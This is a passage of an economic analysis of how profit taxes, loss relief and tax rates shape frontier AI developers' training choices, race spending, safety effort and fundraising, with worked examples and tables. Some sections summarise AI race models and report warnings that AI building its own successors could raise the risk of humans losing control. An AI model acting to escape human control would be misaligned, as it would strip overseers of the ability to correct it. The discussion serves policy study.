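This tax is based on published profits, so it could reach a developer with large deductions. The IRS's *Corporate alternative minimum tax* limits it to companies whose adjusted accounting income averages more than $1 billion a year. The average covers the three consecutive years before the tax year, according to The Tax Adviser. In the six-year schedule, if the accounts match the tax return, the average is a loss of $3.3 billion for years two to four and a profit of $11.7 billion for years three to five, so the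 minimum tax first applies in year six.

Book losses also carry forward under the minimum tax, again up to 80% of a later year's income. In year six the developer deducts its last $8 billion of losses from its $50 billion profit. The 15% minimum tax on the remaining $42 billion is $6.3 billion. The regular tax is higher, at $8.82 billion, so the minimum tax adds nothing.

The minimum tax can increase what a developer owes when its staff receive valuable shares. It allows faster tax write-offs for equipment but makes no adjustment for share pay, according to Bloomberg Law's *OBBBA Restores R&E Expensing, Alters Multinational Tax Strategy*. Suppose the developer's share deduction in year six is $25 billion more than the cost in its accounts. Its taxable income falls to $17 billion and its regular tax to $3.57 billion, but it still owes $6.3 billion under the minimum tax. The extra $2.73 billion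 becomes a credit against regular tax in later years, so the minimum tax is partly an early payment.

The revaluation charges that don't reduce regular tax could weaken the minimum tax. If they stay in the minimum tax's measure of income, Anthropic starts with a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. It would have to earn about $84 billion between July 2026 and the end of 2028 for the three-year test covering 2026 to 2028 to make it subject to the tax. Otherwise, the earliest year it could owe the tax is 2030, and the book losses it carried forward could then cancel 80% of its income. The Treasury's detailed adjustments may remove some of the charges, so this outcome is uncertain.

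The IRS's *Notice 2026-7* (2026) also made the minimum tax milder for companies that do a lot of research, by letting them deduct their leftover domestic research costs from adjusted accounting income as well. Without that change, a company taking the catch-up deductions could have cut its regular tax and then lost part of the benefit to the minimum tax. Bloomberg Government's *Who Won Gold with the Latest CAMT Guidance from Treasury?* calls this relief possibly the most anticipated part of the notice, but warns that companies may spend more time and money working out which options to use.

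### Losses inside a profitable group

Google can deduct its AI research losses from its other profits in the same year, so each dollar lost can save it 21 cents in tax.

If the AI business in the six-year schedule belonged to a group with large profits elsewhere, the group would save $4.2 billion in tax in year one, $3.15 billion in year two and $1.05 billion in year three. A separate developer would save the same $8.4 billion, but in years four to six. Discounted to year one at 10%, the group's savings are worth about $7.9 billion and the separate developer's about $5.7 billion. The same spending therefore costs Google less after tax than it costs OpenAI, even though both face the same tax rate.

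A profitable company that buys a developer can use the developer's losses after the purchase in the same way, by filing a joint tax return. Section 382 would normally limit its use of losses from before the purchase. Investors in a loss-making developer might therefore gain from selling it to a profitable rival before it spends more. Such a sale would leave fewer companies in the race but would not necessarily slow the race down.

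Large write-offs are already common among the profitable companies that supply the AI race. Groz (2026), in *The Companies That Got $83 Billion in Tax Breaks Last Year*, counts $83 billion of 2025 tax breaks for companies tied to the data centre build-out, nearly half of the total for all companies.

### How UK rules differ

British companies can also keep trading losses indefinitely, but those losses can offset only half of a later year's profit above an allowance of £5 million. Companies can generally carry a loss back one year. The main tax rate is 25%. If the developer in the six-year schedule had the same losses and profits in pounds, it would owe about £1.25 billion in year four, £3.75 billion in year five and £7.5 billion in year six, so it would face a significant bill earlier than in the United States.

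But Britain also subsidizes research at some companies that are losing money. Its main research credit is worth about £16 million, after tax, on £100 million of qualifying costs, which can include cloud computing. A company with no tax to pay can receive the credit in cash, within limits linked to its payroll taxes. A loss-making developer in London could therefore receive public money for research in years when it would owe nothing even under a higher profit tax.

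### Tesla's long wait for a tax bill

Tesla shows what can happen after a company with large losses becomes profitable. It had accumulated about $6.1 billion of losses by the end of 2019 and made its first full-year profit in 2020. From 2022 to 2024, it reported about $10.8 billion of US income before tax and only about $48 million of current federal income tax, a rate of 0.4%.

That is much lower than the 4.2% that a company pays if past losses cancel 80% of its income, so the 80% rule can't explain the whole result. Tesla had many of its early losses before 2018, and those can cancel all of a later year's income, although they expire after 20 years. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so it has no such losses. Tesla could also deduct equipment costs quickly and use research credits.

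Share options were another large item. In late 2021 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, exercised options with a gain of roughly $23 billion, nearly four times Tesla's accumulated losses at the end of 2019. The options were old enough to be exempt from the present limit on deductions for executive pay. A developer whose shares rise steeply before staff receive them could similarly build up deductions that have little to do with its losses from training models.

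A company's accounts can also indicate when it expects to use its past losses. It records the value of its unused losses as an asset, but must offset that asset with an allowance while it seems unlikely to earn enough to use them. In late 2023, four years after its last annual loss, Tesla removed much of its allowance and recorded a one-time tax benefit of $5.9 billion. If OpenAI or Anthropic removes much of its own allowance, its accountants will have concluded that it will probably earn enough taxable profit to use those losses.

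## Calculate the effect on one developer's training decision

Tax rules on losses affect the race only if they change what a developer decides to build. Suppose a developer with no other income can spend $10 billion now on a training run. If the run works, the model earns $100 billion in five years, after the cost of serving customers. If it fails, the developer earns nothing. The profit tax rate is 21%, and investors want a return of 15% a year.

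The break-even probability is the lowest chance of success at which a training run is worth its cost. If a tax raises that probability, the developer will drop some runs it would otherwise have started.

### Four versions of the same bet

An investor who can earn 15% a year elsewhere turns $1 into $2.0114 over five years. A prize of $100 billion in five years is therefore worth $100 billion ÷ 2.0114, or $49.72 billion, today. Economists call this conversion discounting.

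The table below shows the run without tax and under three treatments of the loss. With a refund, the government immediately pays the developer 21% of the cost. With a carryforward, the developer gets nothing back now but can deduct the $10 billion from the prize if it wins. With no relief, it pays tax on the whole prize.

| Step (billions of dollars) | No tax | Immediate refund | Carryforward, usable only on success | No loss relief |
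| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund now | 0 | 10 × 21% = 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer's own outlay | 10 | 10 – 2.1 = 7.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Taxable profit on success | – | 100 | 100 – 10 = 90 | 100 |
| Tax in year five | 0 | 21 | 90 × 21% = 18.9 | 21 |
| Prize after tax | 100 | 79 | 81.1 | 79 |
| Its value today (÷ 2.0114) | 49.72 | 39.28 | 40.32 | 39.28 |
| Break-even probability | 10 ÷ 49.72 = 20.1% | 7.9 ÷ 39.28 = 20.1% | 10 ÷ 40.32 = 24.8% | 10 ÷ 39.28 = 25.5% |

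US law is closest to the carryforward column. The 80% cap makes no difference here, because the loss is small compared with the prize.

The developer pays no tax for five years in any of the columns, yet the tax raises its break-even probability in two of them. The carryforward lowers that probability only from 25.5% to 24.8%, while a refund removes the deterrent entirely. A profit tax can still affect OpenAI's current decisions even though the company can carry its losses forward, because a carryforward that has value only on success leaves most of the deterrent in place.

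The carryforward's main weakness is that it is worthless if the run fails. The five-year wait matters much less. If the government added 15% interest a year to the unused loss, the developer could deduct $20.1 billion on success, but the break-even probability would still be 24.2%. The remaining four points of the tax's effect on that probability come from the relief the developer never receives if the run fails.

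A developer with other income can benefit from the deduction even if the new run fails. Suppose Anthropic's existing customers bring in enough profit by year five to absorb the whole loss whether or not the run succeeds. The deduction then saves $2.1 billion in year five, worth $1.04 billion today, and the break-even probability is 22.8%. Google can deduct the loss immediately, so it is in roughly the same position as a developer with a refund.

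### The government as a silent partner

The refund leaves the break-even probability alone because the government pays the same share of the cost as it takes of the prize. Call the cost C, today's value of the prize V, the chance of success p and the tax rate t. Without tax, the run is worth starting if:

p × V > C

With a tax and a full refund, the condition becomes:

p × (1 – t) × V > (1 – t) × C

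The (1 – t) appears on both sides and cancels, so a tax at any constant rate below 100% doesn't change the decision. American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* shows the same cancellation for a fixed-return investment whose cost the company deducts immediately.

The idea dates from the 1940s. Domar and Musgrave's *Proportional Income Taxation and Risk-Taking* (1944) compared taxes that give investors no relief, partial relief and full relief for their losses. They wrote that by taxing an investor's income the Treasury "appoints itself as his partner", who always shares the gains but may not share the losses. In 1948 the economist E. Cary Brown extended the argument to companies that deduct the whole cost of an investment at once. Morrow's *Government as Investor* (2017) explains that the tax a company saves when it makes the investment works like capital from the government, and the tax it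 pays later is the government's return on that capital.

Morrow adds that the US government doesn't choose the investments it helps to pay for. With full refunds, it would in effect hold a 21% stake in every frontier training run, without any say over testing or release.

The refund could even lead to bigger runs. A developer with $10 billion of its own money could afford a run costing $12.66 billion, because the government would pay the other $2.66 billion. Domar and Musgrave found that full loss relief increases total risk-taking for a similar reason. Investors bear a smaller share of each bet, so they make larger bets. A government that added refunds to its profit tax to be fair to young companies might therefore speed up a developer that was short of cash.

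#### Why a new company is different

*Federal Tax Reform* (1945), an essay published by the Federal Reserve, describes an investor who earns a $10,000 salary, pays tax at 25% and loses $2,000 on an investment. Deducting the loss from the salary saves $500 in tax, so the investor is only $1,500 worse off. But a new company that fails has no other income to deduct its loss from. *Federal Tax Reform* suggests that the Treasury pay such companies a refund, which it calls "somewhat unorthodox".

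Morrow reports Brown's view that a one-year write-off with a reasonably long carryforward would probably come very close to full relief. This is reasonable for an established company that is confident of later profits. For a developer that depends on one training run, the carryforward closes only about an eighth of the gap between no relief and a full refund.

Drilling for oil is a similar bet. Boadway and Keen (2009), in *Theoretical Perspectives on Resource Tax Design*, imagine a company that spends $10 million on exploration for a 10% chance of finding deposits worth $160 million. If the government let it deduct the $10 million and took the remaining $150 million, the company would have nothing to gain and $10 million to lose. The government can take at most $60 million on success without making exploration a losing bet on average. The company then has a 10% chance of gaining $90 million,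 which balances a 90% chance of losing $10 million.

At a 25% chance of success, investors need a prize of $80.5 billion to make the $10 billion run worthwhile. Only the other $19.5 billion of the $100 billion is surplus, and the $18.9 billion tax bill takes nearly all of it. Investors who expected a much higher tax at the start would not have paid for the run, though such a tax might look harmless to someone who sees only the successful company's $90 billion profit in year five.

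#### Refunds in practice

Norway pays refunds of this kind to oil companies. According to Norwegian Petroleum's *The petroleum tax system*, companies deduct their investments immediately when calculating the 71.8% special petroleum tax. If they make a loss, the state pays them the special-tax value of that loss the following year. The stated aim is for any project that is profitable before tax to remain profitable after it.

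At that rate, a tax with only a carryforward would raise the training run's break-even probability from 20.1% to about 57%. An immediate refund would leave it unchanged, although companies in Norway lose some of that benefit because they wait a year for the money.

The Centre for Independent Studies (2025), an Australian think tank, doubts that a tax can be neutral in practice. It argues that the government would have to know every company's cost of capital, and that no government can credibly promise full refunds. If the refund is immediate, the government doesn't need to know the cost of capital, because it adds no interest. Boadway and Keen also describe a result by the economists Stephen Bond and Michael Devereux for refunds that arrive later. If a company is certain to get its money eventually, the government only has to add interest at the risk-free rate, which is the same for every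 company.

Credibility is a stronger objection, and Boadway and Keen accept that investors' doubts about the promise will discourage investment. Norway has made such refunds, but its oil companies have paid tax for decades. A government might find it harder to keep paying AI developers that had never made a profit. If OpenAI's tax loss for 2025 had equalled its operating loss of $20.92 billion, a full refund at 21% would have cost the US government $4.4 billion.

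### Whether a later tax bill matters less

Discounting from 2031 to 2026 reduces the tax and the prize in the same proportion, so the tax still takes 18.9% of the prize. The $18.9 billion that the developer owes on success is worth $9.40 billion today, and the $100 billion prize is worth $49.72 billion.

If the prize arrives in year ten instead, its value today falls to $24.72 billion. The break-even probability roughly doubles, to 40.5% without tax and 49.9% with the tax and loss carryforward, so the tax still raises it by 23%.

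A longer wait can increase the effect of the tax. Suppose the prize grows by 15% for each extra year and reaches $201 billion in year ten, so that the break-even probability without tax stays at 20.1%. The developer's $10 billion deduction doesn't grow, so the tax takes a larger share of the prize. The break-even probability with the carryforward rises from 24.8% to 25.1%.

The tax gets weaker only if the developer can pay it after the profit arrives. If the law let the developer pay the tax on its year-five profit in year ten, without interest, the bill would be worth $4.67 billion today, and the break-even probability would fall to 22.2%. The developer gets no such advantage from the loss-making years, because it has no profit yet and so no tax to postpone.

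Postponing the tax by buying new chips doesn't make the original training run more attractive. If the developer spends its whole $90 billion of taxable profit on chips in year five, it avoids $18.9 billion of tax that year. If the chips then earn the 15% a year that investors require, the developer owes about $38 billion on their earnings in year ten, which is worth $18.9 billion in year five when discounted at 15%. The developer gains only if the chips earn more than 15%, and it could have bought those chips whether or not it had a tax bill.

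Delay does reduce the value of loss relief, however. An immediate refund is worth $2.1 billion. With a 30% chance of success, the carryforward is worth $2.1 billion × 30% ÷ 2.0114, or about $0.31 billion. The wait therefore hurts the developer by reducing the value of its deduction, while the tax on its profit stays the same relative to the prize.

Norway's experience suggests that companies do think this way about deductions. In *Proposed amendment to the petroleum taxation system* (2021), the Norwegian Ministry of Finance acknowledged that several oil companies said they used a high required return to value future deductions. The government argued that its earlier rules gave all oil companies the same present value of tax, because they could carry losses forward with interest and collect the remaining tax value when they stopped operating. The ministry proposed immediate write-offs partly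 to remove this disagreement.

### A 50% rate

A higher tax rate has a much larger effect on a developer that can use its loss only if it succeeds. At 50%, the developer owes $45 billion on its $90 billion of taxable profit and keeps $55 billion, which is worth $27.34 billion today. The break-even probability is therefore 10 ÷ 27.34, or 36.6%. With no loss relief, the break-even probability would be 40.2%. With an immediate refund, it would still be 20.1%, because the government would pay half of the cost.

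Whether the tax stops the run depends on how likely the developer thinks success is. The next table gives the expected value of the run today, after subtracting its cost, with the carryforward:

| Developer's estimate of its chance of success | No tax | 21% tax | 50% tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22% | $0.94 billion | –$1.13 billion | –$3.98 billion |
| 30% | $4.92 billion | $2.10 billion | –$1.80 billion |
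| 60% | $19.83 billion | $14.19 billion | $6.41 billion |

A 21% tax changes a developer's decision only if it estimates its chance of success at between 20.1% and 24.8%. A developer that believes its chance is 60% goes ahead even with a 50% tax, although the tax removes about two-thirds of its expected gain. The decision depends on the developer's own estimate, which may be far too high, so the tax is least likely to stop the most overconfident developers.

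Such a developer might still choose a smaller run. Suppose a $10 billion run has a 40% chance of success, and spending another $2 billion would raise that to 44.5%. Without tax, the extra computing is worth buying, because it has to add only 4.0 percentage points to break even. With the 21% tax and a carryforward, it has to add 4.7 points, so the developer would keep to the $10 billion run. An example in which the developer decides only whether to train therefore understates the effect of a profit tax on a developer that is sure to train something.

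Windfall taxes are a particular problem for a developer making a risky bet. If the government adds a 20% windfall tax on taxable profit above $50 billion to the ordinary 21% tax, the developer owes another $8 billion on success, and the break-even probability with the carryforward is 27.5%. Even a full refund at the ordinary rate would leave it at 23.0%, because the government would take 41% of the top half of the prize while paying only 21% of the cost. Boadway and Keen make the general point that a tax rate that rises with profit discourages risky projects.

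Neutrality also requires the rate to stay the same. If the government refunded the loss at 21% and then raised the rate to 50% before the prize arrived, the break-even probability would be 7.9 ÷ 24.86, or 31.8%.

### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The discount rate changes the break-even probability a great deal, but it doesn't change the proportional effect of the tax. If investors require 10% a year, the break-even probability is 16.1% without tax and 19.9% with the tax and carryforward. At 25%, the probabilities are 30.5% and 37.6%. The tax raises the probability by 23% at both rates, as it does at 15%. But if the 15% already includes extra return for the chance that the run fails, the example counts failure twice and every break-even probability is too high.

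The example also discounts a guaranteed tax saving at 15%, the same rate it uses for a risky prize. Anthropic's other profits might guarantee that it can use its deduction, in which case discounting the saving at 4% would reduce the break-even probability from 22.8% to 21.1%. Boadway and Keen assume that investors care only about the average result. Investors who dislike risk would favor a tax with full refunds more than this arithmetic suggests, because refunds narrow the range of possible results.

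The size of the prize matters more. The tax raises the break-even probability from 50.3% to 59.7% for a $40 billion prize, and from 2.0% to 2.5% for a $1 trillion prize. The proportional increase is larger for the $1 trillion prize because the $10 billion deduction barely reduces the tax on it. But few developers that expected a $1 trillion prize would put their chance of success between 2.0% and 2.5%, so the tax would rarely change their decision.

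Some costs are not deductible. If $2 billion of the $10 billion were not deductible, the break-even probability would be 21.2% even with a refund. Founders and researchers who turn down well-paid jobs elsewhere also bear a cost that never appears on the developer's tax return. Boadway and Keen say a tax on surplus profit should not fall on the reward for managerial skill, and the Centre for Independent Studies makes a similar objection about entrepreneurs. Research credits lower the break-even probability.

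The example assumes no past losses, so it overstates how harsh the tax would be for OpenAI. If the developer already has $40 billion of losses that it can use only if the new run succeeds, it deducts $50 billion from the prize, owes $10.5 billion and has a break-even probability of 22.5%. With $70 billion of past losses, it reaches the 80% cap, owes $4.2 billion and has a break-even probability of 21.0%. A profit tax therefore gives a developer with large past losses less reason to abandon its next run than it gives a new company considering the same run.

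## Calculate the effect on a race between developers

A developer with a rival has an extra reason to spend, because a better model can win customers who would otherwise go to the rival. Economists often analyze this kind of race as a Tullock contest, which *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) traces to Gordon Tullock's 1980 work. The contestants choose their spending at the same time, and in the simplest version each one's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

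### Two equal developers

Suppose two equal developers compete for a single prize worth V today. If one spends x and the other spends y, the first expects to gain:

V × x ÷ (x + y) – x

When both developers spend x, one more dollar raises a developer's chance of winning by 1 ÷ (4x), which is worth V ÷ (4x). Each developer keeps spending until an extra dollar is worth only a dollar, which happens when x = V ÷ 4.

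For a $100 billion prize, each developer spends $25 billion, has a 50% chance of winning and expects a net gain of $25 billion. If one raised its spending to $30 billion, its chance would rise to 54.5% but its expected net gain would fall to $24.5 billion. Cutting to $20 billion would also leave it worse off. Both would be better off spending $1 billion each, since their odds would still be even, but then either could gain by spending more.

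### How a profit tax changes their spending

With immediate loss refunds, a tax at rate t shrinks each developer's expected gain by the same share whatever it spends, so its best choice is still to spend V/4.

If only the winner can deduct its costs, an extra dollar of spending brings two benefits. It raises the chance of winning what is now a smaller prize, and it saves t dollars of tax if the developer wins, which is worth t/2 on average. Setting the total equal to one dollar gives:

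[(1 – t)V + tx] ÷ (4x) + t/2 = 1, so x = (1 – t)V ÷ (4 – 3t)

If nobody can deduct anything, the developers are simply competing for a prize of (1 – t)V, and each spends a quarter of that. For a $100 billion prize, each developer spends:

| Treatment of costs | Formula | 21% tax | 50% tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate refund of losses | V/4 | $25.0 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Only the winner deducts | (1 – t)V ÷ (4 – 3t) | $23.4 billion (6% less) | $20.0 billion (20% less) |
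| No deduction | (1 – t)V/4 | $19.8 billion (21% less) | $12.5 billion (50% less) |

The middle row is closest to US law for developers with no other income. A 21% tax on the prize cuts spending by only 6%, because each developer has an even chance of being able to deduct its spending, which lowers the expected after-tax cost. Developers already face the 21% rate, so raising it would have a smaller effect than the table suggests. An increase to 35% would cut current spending by 6%, and an increase to 50% would cut it by 15%.

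These percentages depend on the number of developers and how long the winner must wait to use its deduction. If the wait is five years and investors require a 15% annual return, the 21% tax cuts spending by 14%. With four equal developers and no wait, it cuts spending by 13%, because each has only a one-in-four chance of using the deduction.

The tax cuts spending by less when the odds of winning depend more strongly on spending. If spending twice as much as a rival gave a developer odds of 2.8 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, untaxed spending would be higher, and the 21% tax would cut it by only 3%. If the odds were only 1.4 to 1, the tax would cut spending by 9%.

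*Taxation of rent-seeking activities* (Glazer and Konrad, 1999) identifies conditions under which a tax on profits or spending in contests like this one leaves spending unchanged, and others under which it raises revenue without reducing the firms' profits. For example, a 21% tax on spending leaves the firms' expected profits unchanged. Each developer cuts its spending to $20.7 billion and pays $4.3 billion in tax, so its total outlay is still $25 billion and it still has an even chance of winning. The profit tax with a deduction only for the winner cuts spending by much less, yet it reduces each developer's expected gain by 26%.

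### Incumbents against independents

A higher profit tax deters independent developers but not incumbents such as Google, which deduct their AI costs at once. When an incumbent and an independent compete for a $100 billion prize, the tax changes who is likely to win:

| Tax rate | Incumbent spends | Independent spends | Independent's chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tax | $25.0 billion | $25.0 billion | 50% |
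| 21% | $25.0 billion | $23.3 billion | 48% |
| 50% | $24.5 billion | $18.5 billion | 43% |

At 50%, total spending falls by 14%, and nearly all of the fall comes from the independent.

With more than one incumbent, the tax makes the incumbents speed up. If two incumbents and one independent would each spend $22.2 billion without a tax, a 21% tax leads the independent to cut its spending to $17.4 billion. Each incumbent raises its spending to $23.1 billion, because each dollar is now a larger share of total spending.

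A high enough tax rate drives the independent out of the race. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives a formula for when a contestant stops spending because the prize is worth less to it than to the others. By that formula, an independent facing two incumbents stops when the tax takes half the prize. At a 50% rate, the incumbents spend $25 billion each, 12.5% more than without a tax, but total spending falls by a quarter because the independent spends nothing.

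In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI but warned that the lead could be short-lived because Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure. A higher profit tax would help Google catch up. Once Anthropic made steady taxable profits, the tax would no longer put it at a disadvantage to Google, and would mostly disadvantage OpenAI and new companies.

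A developer that falls behind may also become less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. The participants risked much less than a company does, but the result is a reason not to assume that a developer slowed by a tax will use the extra time for testing.

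### Whether a smaller prize makes rivals more careful

Total spending is a poor measure of danger, because two developers could each spend 6% less and cut their safety teams first. Models of AI races therefore treat how careful a developer is as a separate choice from how much it spends.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that differ in skill and choose how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. If the winner's care is 40%, the chance of disaster is 60%. The model also includes enmity, which is how much worse a rival's safe success is for a team than its own. Enmity runs from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster.

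When teams know each other's skill, the leader's care equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to 100%. If the leader took more care, the runner-up would gain by cutting corners to overtake it.

A profit tax can reduce enmity in this model. Suppose a team values a safe world as much as it values the profit from winning. It gets 2 if it wins safely, 1 if a rival does, and 0 in a disaster, so its enmity is 0.5. With a lead of 0.2, it takes 40% care. A 50% profit tax reduces the value of winning to 1.5 and enmity to one third. The team then takes 60% care, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 40%.

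But a team that cares only about profit gets nothing if it loses, so its enmity is 1 and it takes only 20% care, with or without the tax. The tax makes a developer more careful only if a disaster would destroy something the developer values besides money.

Gan (2026) reaches a similar answer about speed in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three developers decide how much of their computing power to use for research on more capable models. If there is a catastrophe, all three lose everything. Otherwise, each keeps a basic business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much as that business. The race runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. It takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a published scenario and does not offer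 them as forecasts.

An ordinary profit tax that takes the same share of the basic business and the prize would not change how fast the developers race, because it scales down everything they stand to win or lose by the same proportion. A windfall tax on the prize alone would slow them. If it took two-thirds of the prize, Gan's equation implies a race of about 29 months and a chance of catastrophe of about 49%. Even a tax that heavy would achieve much less than a common rule chosen to maximize the developers' joint payoff, which would stretch the race to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%.

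The model leaves out the cost of computing power because each developer already has some. It therefore tests how fast a developer would choose to go with that computing power, not how much more it would buy.

A tax that drove out one developer might also slow the rest considerably, since the race in Gan's model takes about 28 months with two developers instead of three. This result assumes that each developer adds more to the total danger when there are fewer of them. If each adds a fixed amount instead, losing one weakens the incentive to race only slightly. *Racing to the precipice* also finds that extra teams can increase the danger of disaster.

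Paying for safety research out of tax revenue may reduce risk less than expected, because developers may speed up when the risk is lower. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same speed. But they speed up, so the chance falls only to 66%.

The tax also raises the cost of computing relative to the prize. A developer with an even chance of using its deduction saves an average of 10.5 cents in tax on each dollar of costs but pays 21 cents in tax on each dollar of the prize, so its costs rise by about 13% relative to the prize. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) found in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* that, in a race between equals, more expensive computing promotes safety only if performance scales faster than safety as developers use more resources. If safety scales faster, more expensive computing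 makes the race more dangerous.

Their results on subsidies are relevant here because the advantage Google gets from an immediate deduction works much like a subsidy. They found that subsidizing the more productive developer, or one that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, is often better for safety than subsidizing the others. Subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more careful often makes things worse. A profit tax favors whichever developer has other income, regardless of how careful it is.

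#### The decision to release first

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) looks at the end of the race, when each side decides whether to deploy a powerful AI before its rival does. A catastrophe would hurt both sides equally, whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out when a developer compares deploying first with deploying second. Each side deploys as soon as the expected benefit of being first covers the cost of deployment.

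Suppose deployment costs $10 billion and the AI has a 50% chance of being safe. If the winner takes everything, a developer deploys once the AI is worth $20 billion. A 50% profit tax with no deductions would raise that threshold to $40 billion, while a tax with full refunds would leave it at $20 billion. Neither tax would delay a developer that expected its AI to be worth $1 trillion.

Tan proposes sharing the prize with the loser, which raises the threshold without limit as the loser's share approaches half. Tax revenue that the government keeps gives a rival no reason to accept second place.

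### What developers say drives them

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its success depends largely on developing the best frontier intelligence. Anthropic also warned that model capabilities might advance faster than its ability to develop safety measures for them.

According to Mowshowitz, the business plan in Anthropic's prospectus centers on "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. The company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports that Claude led none of Anthropic's model research and development in February 2026 and 26% of it in August. Anthropic also warns, in *When AI builds itself*, that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control.

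If a lead in using AI to build AI compounds, a little extra spending early in the race could decide the winner. In the two-developer contest, the tax has less effect when the outcome is more sensitive to spending. The tax also shrinks the prize for winning, but a company that expects to fail if it falls behind would still face that risk.

### Motives that a profit tax does not reach

Developers hope to gain more than profit from winning. Researchers want the credit for being first, and a tax does not reduce it. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. According to its prospectus, Anthropic's founders also get 50.1% of the shareholder vote on most matters through a share that carries no right to profits. They can own other shares that carry this right, but a profit tax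 does not weaken their control.

Fear of a careless rival can be a stronger motive than money. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and cites remarks by Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman as examples. Suppose a developer believes that its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%, that the prize is worth $1 trillion, and that a catastrophe would cost it the equivalent of $10 trillion. Being first is then worth $900 billion in expected profit and another $1 trillion in reduced danger. A 50% tax on the profit reduces the total from $1.9 trillion to $1.45 trillion, a cut of only 24%. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, so this motive could be large.

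A profit tax could speed up developers that also have non-financial reasons to win, because deductions cover part of the cost of winning while the non-financial benefits go untaxed. If winning were worth $100 billion in profit and another $100 billion in non-financial benefits to each of the two equal developers, each would spend $50 billion without a tax. If only the winner could deduct its spending, each would spend $53.1 billion under a 21% tax and $60 billion under a 50% tax. In this contest, the tax increases spending whenever the non-financial benefits are worth more than a third of the profit. With immediate refunds for losses, any non-financial benefit is enough. Investors who want only profit might refuse to fund the extra spending, so this result applies best to founders who control their company and have plenty of cash.

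### Rivals abroad

A US tax increase would not apply to most of a Chinese developer's profits. In the two-developer contest, a rival not subject to the tax spends exactly as much as an incumbent with full refunds. A 50% US tax would therefore leave an independent American developer with a 43% chance of beating an equal foreign rival, and would barely slow the rival down.

Governments also have reasons to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries competing for a prize, which is the winner's advantage over the loser. A tax on company profits doesn't change that advantage, and a government that wants to win may subsidize its developers instead of taxing them. A company can also share its government's reasons for racing. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns of authoritarian governments using AI to build surveillance states and says it is committed to working with free societies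 to counter this.

Restraint by one developer or one country does not solve the problem. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic supports a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stop under the same conditions. In Gan's model, when one developer slows to the pace that is best for all developers jointly, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace, and the danger falls by much less than it would if the same limit applied to every developer.

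## Trace the tax into share prices and fundraising

A developer that spends more than it earns usually covers the difference by selling new shares. The buyers get a claim on profits that may be years away, so the price they will pay depends partly on how much tax they expect the company to owe on those profits.

Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a research note for the data firm PitchBook, estimates that the company would need $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after running costs, equipment and tax) in 2030 to justify its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. This assumes that investors want a 12% annual return and expect 3% annual growth after 2030. A stream that starts at $135 billion and grows by 3% a year is worth 135 ÷ (0.12 – 0.03), or $1.5 trillion, in 2030. Discounting that over four years at 12% gives $953 billion, which is close to the actual valuation even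 though the calculation leaves out everything Anthropic earns before 2030.

Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic needs to bring in Amazon-style earnings*, estimated the profit Anthropic would need to justify the $2 trillion valuation that some investors hoped for in August. Companies in the Nasdaq 100 index traded at an average of 34 times the past year's profit and 25 times the next year's. At those multiples, Anthropic would need to make between $59 billion and $79 billion a year. To keep $79 billion after a 21% tax, it would have to earn $100 billion before tax. At a 31% rate, it would have to earn $114.5 billion, or buyers would pay less for its shares.

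### The money raised so far

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, $40 billion in a round announced in March 2025 and $122 billion in March 2026 (The Energy Mag, *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates*, 2026). Most of the last round came from Amazon, which agreed to invest $50 billion, and from Nvidia and SoftBank, which put in $30 billion each. But $35 billion of Amazon's money depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round*, 2026).

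Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 and went public in November. The offering initially raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The banks then used their option to buy more shares, which took the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that, and existing shareholders who sold got the rest (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC.

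| Date | Developer | Money raised | Valuation after the round | Share of the company sold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | 4.2% |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | $300 billion | 13.3% |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14.3% |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | $117.6 billion | About $1.5 trillion | About 8% |

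The last column measures dilution, the fall in the existing owners' share of the company when it issues new shares.

### How a later tax lowers today's price

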